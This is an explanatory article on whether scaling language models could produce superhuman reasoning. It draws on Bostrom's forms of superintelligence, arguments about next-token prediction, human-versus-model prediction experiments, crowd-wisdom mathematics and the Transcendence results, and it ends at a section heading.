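# Could scaling language models produce superhuman reasoning, and would the result be one superintelligence or a collective one?

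## What do superhuman reasoning, individual superintelligence and collective superintelligence mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intellectual ability far above the human one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He left open whether it would be a single computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have since become the leading candidate. They learn from text that millions of people wrote, and developers have made them more capable largely by building them bigger and running them longer. Researchers disagree about whether this approach can produce a machine that reasons better than the best humans, given that it learns from human writing. They also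 disagree about whether the result would be a single mind of higher quality or a collective whose strength comes from its numbers. Some of the disagreement is only verbal, because "scale", "superhuman" and "collective" each have several meanings.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The network has layers of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights or parameters, determine what it computes. Training software sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's predictions with real examples and adjusting the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely.

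Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers train the network on a very large body of text, most of it written by humans, and it learns to predict each next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As the network improves, its loss falls. The loss is the average of −log₂ *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 2 bits if the model gave it a probability of one quarter, 1 bit if one half, and zero if the model was certain of it. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or another exam question, since both occur in the text it learned from.

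Developers then train the base model further, partly through more imitation on smaller sets of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training strengthens the tendencies that led to successful ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between answers, so human judgement remains the standard. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and programming, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the model can be rewarded for a solution that no person has written down.

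Unlike pretraining and reinforcement learning, inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can use more of it by running many attempts, or by letting the model write a longer series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model (one that developers have trained to produce such chains) considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean. An agent is a running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools, such as a web browser.

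In the strict sense, "scale alone" means pretraining with more parameters, data and compute, without changing the method. In the loose sense, it also includes more reinforcement learning and more inference compute (compute at the time of use). The difference has become important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (everything after the base model) and inference compute, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and larger pretraining runs. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI models that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were reasoning systems, so their scores are evidence for scale in the loose sense but provide little evidence about pretraining by itself.

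Better algorithms fall outside both senses, though they are often given the same name. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), then round down. Without the gain from algorithms, the product is 3.75.

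### Reasoning, knowledge, speed and volume

Superhuman reasoning means drawing correct conclusions that the best human experts, given ample time, do not reach. Language models have other superhuman traits that are easy to mistake for it, the most familiar being knowledge. Models can recall specific facts on more topics than an encyclopedia covers, but *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on the use of these systems in emergencies, treats inferring "superhuman intelligence" from this as a misconception. A person with a good library can look up the same facts, though it takes longer.

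Genewein and colleagues illustrate speed with models that take in several books within seconds, and volume with a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated. The size of the batch is no evidence that any single manuscript contains an idea beyond a good mathematician's reach. A better candidate for superhuman reasoning is another item on their list, a machine-made proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can produce infinite values in finite time. If the proof is correct, it would show superhuman reasoning rather than just speed if specialists would not have found one with more time.

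*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, illustrates the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A fair test of reasoning would equalize everything except quality. It would give a human expert a library, assistants and years to work, then check whether the machine still reaches results the expert does not.

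If a mind were fast enough, an observer would struggle to tell whether it was faster than a human mind or better. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and so could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, far more than any human expert could do in a lifetime.

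### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" needs a comparison group, and writers pick very different ones. The lowest standard in common use is the average person. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), a score is called "superhuman" if it is above average human accuracy on the same questions. That is a low standard for a physics exam. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a somewhat higher standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

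A widely used scheme, the "Levels of AGI" of Morris and colleagues, compares machines with skilled adults. In the version reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso system the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The scheme rates breadth separately from depth. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) cites the Go program AlphaGo as a system with superhuman depth that is not competent at anything else. The reproduced table instead rates AlphaGo as a virtuoso and its successor AlphaZero as superhuman, so people can disagree about a system's level even when the scale uses percentiles. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such narrow systems "savants" and includes the pocket calculator among them.

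The next standard above the best individual is the research community. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field, who work on a single problem for ten years. The system must also do this in perhaps a tenth of the time. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, since they could otherwise win by building an ASI and giving it the problem. The highest standard is humanity as a whole. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a superintelligence performs intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can.

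One machine can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that AI is already smarter than any human if intelligence means average performance across all possible problems, because a single person can only ever learn a small part of what people collectively can. The premise is true, but the average is a poor guide to reasoning. A model that beat nine in ten specialists in each of a thousand fields would have a far higher average than any person who ever lived, yet some people in every one of those fields would reason better. The relevant comparison for superhuman reasoning is with the best expert in the field or, as a harder test, with the research community.

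### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the source of most of the vocabulary for what a superintelligence might be like. In chapter 3 he separates three forms, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote his definitions:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects which together, over a wide range of general fields, do far better than "any current cognitive system".
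- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

The speed form is the easiest to picture. Biological neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Bostrom compares this with a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that we can't conclude much from clock speed alone, because the brain does far more in parallel. A collective grows stronger when somebody adds members or organises them better, and it suits tasks that can be split into parts. The quality form is the hardest for us to describe because it would be more intelligent than we are. Bostrom compares the gap between it and us to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have a certain cognitive capacity and people who lack it. An individual superintelligence is this quality form, a single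 system whose thinking is of much higher quality than any human's.

The forms differ in what each can do directly. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thought any of them could eventually build the others, so they could all indirectly achieve the same things. People disagree about how much one better mind could do that a large group of lesser minds could not.

These definitions use different baselines, which makes the forms hard to compare. Quality superintelligence is measured against a human mind, and collective superintelligence against the best cognitive system now in existence, including companies, governments and scientific fields. In 1998 Bostrom excluded such bodies altogether, arguing that they are not intellects because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he allowed that a group could qualify in principle, but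 only if it surpassed every group of the early twenty-first century by a wide margin. He conceded that humanity's present collective intelligence might look close to superintelligent from a Pleistocene baseline. A single machine could therefore count as an individual superintelligence because it far outthinks every single human, while a team of machines with the same results would fall short, since a large laboratory already does much that no single human can. Predictions about which form will arrive first mean little until both are held to the same standard. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by setting one very high standard for everything and allowing that a single ASI may consist of millions of running instances.

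### Three things people call "collective"

"Collective" can refer to the very large number of people whose writing a language model is trained on. The model stores knowledge they wrote down in a single set of weights. No one person has ever had more than a fraction of all human skills, because skills do not pass easily between people. *Human ≠ AGI* argues that a machine could, at least in theory, have all of them.

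"Collective" can also refer to a group of agents working together. Such groups are easy to create in software. As Bostrom observed in the online magazine Edge, each new copy of an artificial intellect can start with everything its predecessors learned, unlike a human recruit. Copies of the same model can also share what they learn later by exchanging weight changes. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such a society might consist of a huge number of nearly identical sub-agents cooperating extremely closely, or of very diverse specialists that organise themselves through something like a market.

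"Collective superintelligence" can also mean a network of people and machines. Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI to develop the idea, uses the term in VentureBeat for large groups of humans connected by AI agents. Conversation works best among four to seven people, so his software splits a crowd into small chat rooms and places a language-model agent in each. Each agent sums up the views in its own room and shares them in a neighbouring room as if it were a participant there, which spreads arguments through the whole crowd.

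In one test, 240 people looked at a photograph of a jar holding 659 gumballs and estimated the number. In an ordinary survey, the average person was off by 361, and the mean of all the answers was off by 163. ChatGPT 4.0, long since superseded, was off by 279. Then the software divided the same 240 people into 47 groups, and after four minutes of linked conversation their joint answer was off by 82. The test used only one jar, the method's inventor reported the results, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the same picture a second time. Estimating a quantity is also very different from working through a chain of reasoning. But the test clearly illustrates this kind of collective, in which people do the thinking and machines carry messages between them.

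A language model can learn from millions of people and still reason as an individual. Suppose a doctor describes a puzzling patient to one running copy of a model, and the answer draws on a case report from Lisbon, a pharmacology textbook and patients' posts on a forum. The people who wrote these texts supplied the knowledge, but they take no part in the answer. They never see the question and cannot object to the reply, which would be the same if they all stopped writing tomorrow. A single network produces the answer through a single chain of thought. The system does not meet Bostrom's definition of a collective, because its parts would have to be intellects, and a text is not an intellect. If such a model came to reason far better than any human, it would be an individual superintelligence. A collective can also exist without any pooled human knowledge. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against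 itself, without any human games, so a thousand copies of it that chose their moves by vote would be a collective of this kind.

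## Does learning to predict human text limit a model to human ability?

People wrote almost everything a base model learns from, and pretraining rewards the model only for predicting what they wrote. This suggests that pretraining cannot take a model beyond human ability. A perfect imitator of human writing would write like a human, mistakes included, and more parameters or data would only make the imitation more exact.

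Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.* describes and rejects the argument that learning to predict human text limits a model to human ability. According to this argument, GPT-N, some future member of OpenAI's GPT series, could always predict internet text by modelling the people who typed it, so it seems to need no knowledge or skill that they lack. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so the genome doesn't appear in the text and the model doesn't need to know it. The same goes for proofs that no mathematician can find.

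Training a model to predict human text pushes what it writes toward the human level, but this doesn't limit its ability to that level, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The average loss is H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*), where *p* is the true probabilities of human text and *q* is the model's. H(*p*) is the unpredictability of the text itself, and D(*p*‖*q*), which is never negative, measures how far *q* is from *p*. The loss is therefore lowest when *q* equals *p*. If a developer let such a perfect model write freely, no statistical test could tell its documents from human ones, and on average they would be exactly as wise and as foolish.

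### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to human ability. His example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves.

Suppose someone picks the primes 1009 and 1013, multiplies them and writes "1022117, 1009, 1013". The writer needs only one multiplication, but a model that reads from left to right has to predict 1009 from the product alone. If it can predict only that a four-digit prime comes next, it can give each of the 1,061 four-digit primes an equal probability, for a loss of about 10 bits. A model that can factor the product loses at most 1 bit, because either prime could come first. Dividing the product by the first prime then gives the second.

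Yudkowsky used factoring to show that a model's loss can keep falling well past the ability of whoever wrote the text. In his example, a text gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A writer can produce this text by multiplying the primes, which a laptop does instantly even if each has 300 digits. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product. Anyone with a pocket calculator and some patience can factor 1,022,117, but no publicly known method can factor the product of two 300-digit primes in any practical time. A model that cannot factor it incurs nearly 1,000 bits of loss on the first prime. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to succeed with large primes.

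The example also shows how a perfect imitator could do something no human can. The lists it writes on its own would look just like human lists, but if a user types in a product whose factors nobody knows, the best prediction of the rest of the line is the correct factors.

Yudkowsky's second example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A system that only had to produce realistic pairs could choose the text first and then hash it. That would be enough for a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator trained to produce output that a second network can't distinguish from real data. A predictor is given the hash first, so it has to reverse the hash to predict the text.

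Ordinary documents contain milder versions of the same problem. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which the scientists ran because they couldn't predict that outcome. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Writers spend hours or days on a text, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in what Yudkowsky guessed were about 200 serial steps. The model must also predict human mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows you well enough to guess your errors and perform them on stage, without being as error-prone as you are. In his last example, somebody invents the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no effort, but giving it a probability of 20% in advance would require an extraordinary understanding of the speaker. Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task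 is harder than being a human.

The point is easy to miss. In AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a more recent restatement, the writer admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

Some text on the internet does not come from human thinking. Nardo gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. If the training text includes many of these games, a model has to find Stockfish's moves to predict them well. A user could then play superhuman chess by typing in the opening of a supposed game between two Stockfish engines and playing whatever move the model predicts. This works even though a human uploaded the games. Nardo suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, and that humans are the part of it that touches the keyboard. In the chess case, though, the data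 already contains examples of the superhuman skill for the model to copy. The primes are a harder case, because the model would have to do something that nobody did in producing the text.

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) applies the argument to scientific discovery. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical model that learns only from texts written up to 1601 and has to predict the journal of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the planets' positions for years without finding the law behind them, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data. The better the model could calculate when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky, the lower its loss on Brahe's entries would be. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the network captured the planets'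 motion, even though Brahe never understood it.

However, a low loss on the journal would not prove that the model had found Kepler's laws. Astronomers had predicted the reversals of Mars for more than a thousand years using circles upon circles, and a network could learn a similar method. A note on the same page mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. The page also cites AlphaGo, which learned from human games and went on to beat the best players. This is weak evidence about prediction alone, because AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself and searched through possible moves during a game. The website claims only that predicting humans is enough to surpass them "in principle". Whether present architectures, training methods and data are good enough is a separate question.

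### Models already predict text better than people do

To test whether language models can predict text better than humans, researchers can give people the same task. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built an online game in which players guessed the most likely next token in a random passage of web text, saw the right answer, and moved on to the next token. Sixty people, some of them staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory and others from a Facebook group, earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

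Human players guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap may exist because players had not studied how the software cuts words into fragments, called tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. But this also excluded rare names, which models know better than people do, so the researchers could not tell how much of the change came from removing awkward fragments. On another large collection of text, GPT-Neo models were about equally accurate on documents inside and outside their training set, so memorisation of the passages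 probably mattered little.

Guessing the single likeliest token is still not quite the task that models train on. No human can give a probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, so the team designed a second game. Fifty-four people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one that a small model, GPT-2 small, had generated. They chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. Each answer gives a ratio between two probabilities, and because all the probabilities must add up to 1, the ratios are enough to work out the probability *h*(*y*) that people implicitly give to the true token *y*:

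*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

The sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary, and the researchers estimated it from a small sample. People again did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the first because the test used only 120 passages, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are bad at stating exact probabilities even when they have a good sense of what comes next.

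Newer models have moved further ahead of people at predicting text. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reviewed studies that compare models' predictions with the time people take to read each word. People read predictable words faster, and for years, the better a model predicted text, the better its probabilities matched human reading times. In studies since about 2022, better predictors have matched reading times less well, because strong models predict many words that still slow human readers down. Oh and Linzen reproduced this reversal in two collections of reading times. Neither they nor the studies they reviewed tested people and models directly against each other, as the token game did.

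Oh and Linzen attribute the models' lead to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on as many as 15 trillion. A model trained on that much text probably knows that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so it can predict the word "Tupelo" where many readers can't. Models also have near-perfect access to the earlier parts of a document. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while human readers have forgotten much of the wording. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for this explanation preliminary, but it fits the finding that proper names are much less surprising to large models than to people.

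Neither kind of memory is reasoning. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 even though they are worse at predicting text. Writing requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires the right odds for all of them, which depend partly on details no reader cares about, such as whether this author prefers "but" or "however". A model can therefore predict text better than every human by storing more names and better statistics on style, and still be unable to follow an argument.

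The ceiling argument is false as a claim about prediction, since even small models passed the human level years ago. But although the task may be harder than being a human, as Yudkowsky's essay argues, it doesn't follow that a model that does it better than people is cleverer than they are. A network with 125 million parameters can predict text better than people can, and it isn't cleverer than they are.

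### What the average loss rewards

The best possible predictor of human text may have to be superhuman, but training may never produce a model close to it. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so an ability's effect on the loss is proportional to how often it helps. Suppose a model could learn to factor numbers like 1,022,117, and this saved 10 bits on one token in a billion. Its average loss would fall by 0.00000001 bits per token. Learning a punctuation habit that saved 0.1 bits on one token in a hundred would lower the loss by 0.001 bits per token, 100,000 times as much. A network too small to learn both would therefore do better to learn the punctuation.

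A model could learn the ability even if text rarely calls for it. Something that happens once in a billion tokens happens 15,000 times in 15 trillion, which might be plenty of practice. But training works by small adjustments, and each has to lower the loss a little. Half a method for factoring large numbers doesn't help predict the prime factors, so training has no gradual path to the whole method. A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which may be too little for a long calculation. The 200 serial steps that Yudkowsky mentions make the task harder and put parts of it out of reach.

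How strongly training favours superhuman reasoning depends largely on whether such reasoning is a collection of rare tricks or one general skill. A general skill that saved 0.01 bits on one token in ten would reduce the loss as much as the punctuation quirk, and training would steadily push the model towards it. It is hard to say how much of the remaining loss better reasoning could remove, because some of it is due to chance, such as which of two synonyms a writer picked.

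A long critical reply under Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point. The critic agrees that text prediction has no human ceiling but thinks Yudkowsky argued for this badly. Human brains also learn by prediction, and their task of predicting what the senses will report next has no upper limit either. A friend of the critic worked on the particle-collision data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. To make sense of what was on the screen, the friend's brain needed a model of enormous numbers of collisions and of the detectors that recorded them. If an unlimited task were enough to make the learner unlimited, people would be unlimited too. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel between people and language models, calling a person a predictor of the next "sense-datum".

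The critic argues that the important question is how a limited system uses its resources. People would love to predict lottery numbers, but that tells us almost nothing about what they can do. The critic applies the same reasoning to human errors. Nobody can predict random slips with a reasonable amount of resources, so a sensible predictor ignores them. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the faulty steps that led the human to it. This is a good answer to the example of the actress, because a model that predicts a fallacy by reasoning fallaciously hasn't recognized the error.

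Another commenter imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is doing no better than chance, however hard perfect play is.

Readers argued about this again when they later reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One defender said the essay was meant to claim only that a model at about the human level can still lower its loss by getting smarter, not to compare two tasks at their theoretical limits. The critic replied that the dispute had only ever been about the step claiming that predicting text is harder than being a human. A third reader thought Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a weaker statement, that being human is not enough to solve the task, and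 preferred Nardo's post because it claims no more than that. The weaker statement is enough to refute the argument that human ability is a ceiling, but it leaves open how far actual training gets.

### Capable of more than it writes

Even if training produced a model that could outthink people, it might still write like a person, because it learned to predict human text. This is the main claim of Roger Dearnaley's *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), where "FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself at explosive speed. Dearnaley treats a language model as a simulator of authors. The simulated author can't be more capable than the model, but it can be far less capable. An enormous model could portray a person with an IQ of 100 more accurately than any novelist or actor could, and its output would still show only average intelligence.

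He accepts that a big enough model could do something useful that no human writer can. Groups of people write encyclopedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with much debate and many rounds of editing, and the model could learn to produce such texts in a single pass. But he expects this kind of gain to reach a limit, because the training text contains nothing by an author with an IQ of 1,000, or even above 200.

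A developer could try to push the model beyond its training data, but Dearnaley expects this to get harder the further it goes. We can easily imagine a cleverer person who solves the same problems faster, or who reliably solves ones that others solve only sometimes. It's much harder to imagine how someone would solve problems nobody has solved, how several such new abilities would combine, or what a person would know after growing up among equally clever teachers and colleagues. Film writers have this trouble even with characters only somewhat cleverer than themselves, which is why Dearnaley finds most movie geniuses unconvincing. He guesses that a model could reach an IQ of perhaps 240 by extrapolating beyond its data.

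After that, he argues, it needs about an internet's worth of new text, all written by simulated authors at the new level. He estimates the computation required with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a fitted rule under which training text should grow in proportion to model size. An author 2.4 times as smart needs a model at least 2.4 times as large, so the new internet has to be 2.4 times as big, and each word takes 2.4 times as much computation to generate. The total is 2.4 × 2.4, or 5.76, times the computation needed to simulate the first internet, which developers got almost free because people had already written it. In general, each step that makes the authors *k* times smarter takes *k*² times as much computation as the last. If computing power grows only *k*-fold between steps, each step takes *k* times longer than the one before. Some of the new text would also have to report experiments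 that somebody must carry out.

Dearnaley's arithmetic is less sound than the idea behind it. An IQ score describes a person's rank in the population, so "2.4 times as smart" has no definite meaning. He concedes that an IQ of 1,000 may not be a meaningful concept and defines it instead by the computation needed to simulate such a person. He also admits to choosing a growth rate for computing power that gave an interesting result. He treats the data as the work of human-level authors, which leaves out much of what Nardo had in mind, such as measurements and machine output. But people wrote most of the text that shows reasoning step by step, and a model that learns to reason from their examples has no examples of better reasoning.

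One commenter on the critical reply to Yudkowsky suggested a way to test how far a model depends on human examples. The model would forecast how a news story will turn out, first by predicting the outcome directly and then by predicting what a person would write while thinking the question through. If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans have found useful, and those steps work for the model for the same reason that they work for us. The commenter thought each method would do better in some respects, since models have picked up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. The value of a written chain of thought suggests that much of what models can do comes from copying such steps.

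### Asking for a person who does not exist

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model trained on human text could surpass human ability. He said that a good enough network could be asked what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and could work out the answer even though such a person may never have existed. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. To predict them well, he argued, a model has to learn what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and it can then combine these causes in ways that no actual person does. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

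A language model could plausibly go modestly beyond the people whose text it learned from. If it has learned what separates a careful argument from a careless one, and a well-read author from an ignorant one, it might well portray someone more careful and better read than any real author. Portraying someone with an insight that nobody in the data has is harder. The model never has to predict text by such a person during pretraining, so pretraining never corrects its wrong guesses about what that person would write.

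A language model may also answer a different question from the one the user has in mind. One reader of Nardo's post thought it conceivable that GPT-N, given a page that begins by announcing a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), would continue with a valid proof. But so far, mostly cranks, novelists and jokers have written openings like this, and an accurate predictor would take that into account. Asking for a genius has the same weakness, since many of the geniuses in the training text are fictional.

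When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever sounded less confident about what models can do with their data. He said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager has seen a tiny fraction of the text that a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. Sutskever compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, but who will probably have a less successful career than a classmate who did very well after 100 hours. He was sure that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform everything. He did not take back his earlier argument, but it requires a model to work out how a person cleverer than anyone in the data would think. That is an extreme case of generalising, so if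 he is right about this weakness, it should limit models most there.

These objections are weaker in fields where answers can be checked without relying on human writing, and Dearnaley made an exception for such fields in a postscript. Software can check a sufficiently detailed mathematical proof, and automated tests can check a small program, so in these fields a model could generate its own training material and keep only what passes, or learn from reward. He thought this might take models far beyond human level in mathematics, perhaps long before it happened in the sciences, where it takes much longer to find out whether research is correct and valuable.

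## How can a model outperform everyone whose work it learned from?

A model that only imitates people can sometimes outperform every one of them, even without software to check its answers, because people make different mistakes, which can cancel out. The classic demonstration is a contest at a 1906 fair, where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an online post, applies this example to language models. It reports that the median of the 787 guesses that the statistician Francis Galton collected was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the ox's actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

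A guess can be wrong in two ways. It may share a bias with the other guesses, for instance if everyone underestimates large animals. It also contains noise, the part of the error that differs from person to person. If the shared bias is *b* and the noise is independent with variance σ², the average of *n* guesses has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*

Adding people shrinks the second term toward zero and leaves the first unchanged. A reader of the post pointed out that only the crowd as a whole has to be unbiased. If each visitor had been unbiased, Galton could have averaged repeated guesses from one person.

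### Counting votes

Many questions have a right answer rather than a quantity to average, and for these a crowd can vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, which goes back to an 18th-century French mathematician, covers an odd number *n* of voters who choose between two answers. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

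where *k*, the number of voters who are right, runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

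A larger majority is also more likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of *d* votes is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). A 51–50 vote among the 101 voters is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter, while a 61–40 vote is right more than 99.9% of the time.

The majority's advantage depends on the voters making independent errors. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out that correlated errors and systematic biases can reduce or even reverse that advantage. When nine language models voted in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their errors had been independent.

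### A vote inside one model

A single model can hold a vote of this kind among the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. An "expert" in their theory is anyone who produced training data, however unskilled. Expert *i* is a function *f*ᵢ that gives, for every input *x*, a probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) for every possible output *y*. In chess, *x* is the game so far and *y* is the next move. A reward scores each output, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns on a set of test inputs. A trained model *f̂* transcends its *k* experts if it beats the best of them:

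*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

The theory assumes that every expert is equally likely to have produced any given example. A model with unlimited data and capacity matches its data exactly, so it learns the average of all the experts, called their mixture:

*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

Drawing an answer from the mixture is the same as picking an expert at random for each question. The model's reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. The paper's first result is therefore that, in this setting, an exact imitator never outperforms the best expert.

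A model can outperform the people it learned from by not imitating them exactly. When a model runs, a setting called temperature controls how it draws an output from its probabilities. At temperature 1, it uses the probabilities as they are. For other temperatures τ, the usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always chooses the most probable output. The formula in *Transcendence* differs slightly but has the same limit.

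Zhang and Malach (2024), in a shorter account with the same title, illustrate the effect with two players. Each finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one particular bad move, which is different for each player. Their mixture gives 40% to the right move and 30% to each bad one. At a temperature of 0.1 the right move's share rises to about 90%, and at zero the model always plays it, although both players are wrong more often than right. A single vote by each player wouldn't have found the right move, because each player's most frequent move is a bad one. The mixture reflects how often each player would choose each move, as if both had voted many times.

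Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is that a model outperforms the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if, and only if, always choosing the most probable output does. They also proved that this condition holds in two cases. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but gives a random one some fraction of the time. In the second, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two areas.

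The second case is surprising because most of the experts know nothing about any given question. If one of ten specialists knows the right move and the other nine guess at random among 20 possible moves, the right move gets a probability of 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/20, or 14.5%, and each wrong move gets 4.5%. The right move is the most likely because the nine spread their guesses across all the moves. If all nine made the same wrong move, it would get 90%.

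The theory also assumes that every test input can occur in training. This fails in chess after about move 15, when almost every game is new. Zhang and colleagues think the network handles new positions by representing similar positions in similar ways, but they say the theory would need to drop the assumption to cover reasoning. The theorem also treats an answer as one choice, whereas a language model builds a long answer one token at a time. Suppose 40% of writers solve a problem by one method, and 60% begin with another but then split evenly among three different conclusions. At temperature zero, the model begins with the second method and reaches a conclusion that only 20% of writers chose.

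### Chess players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500

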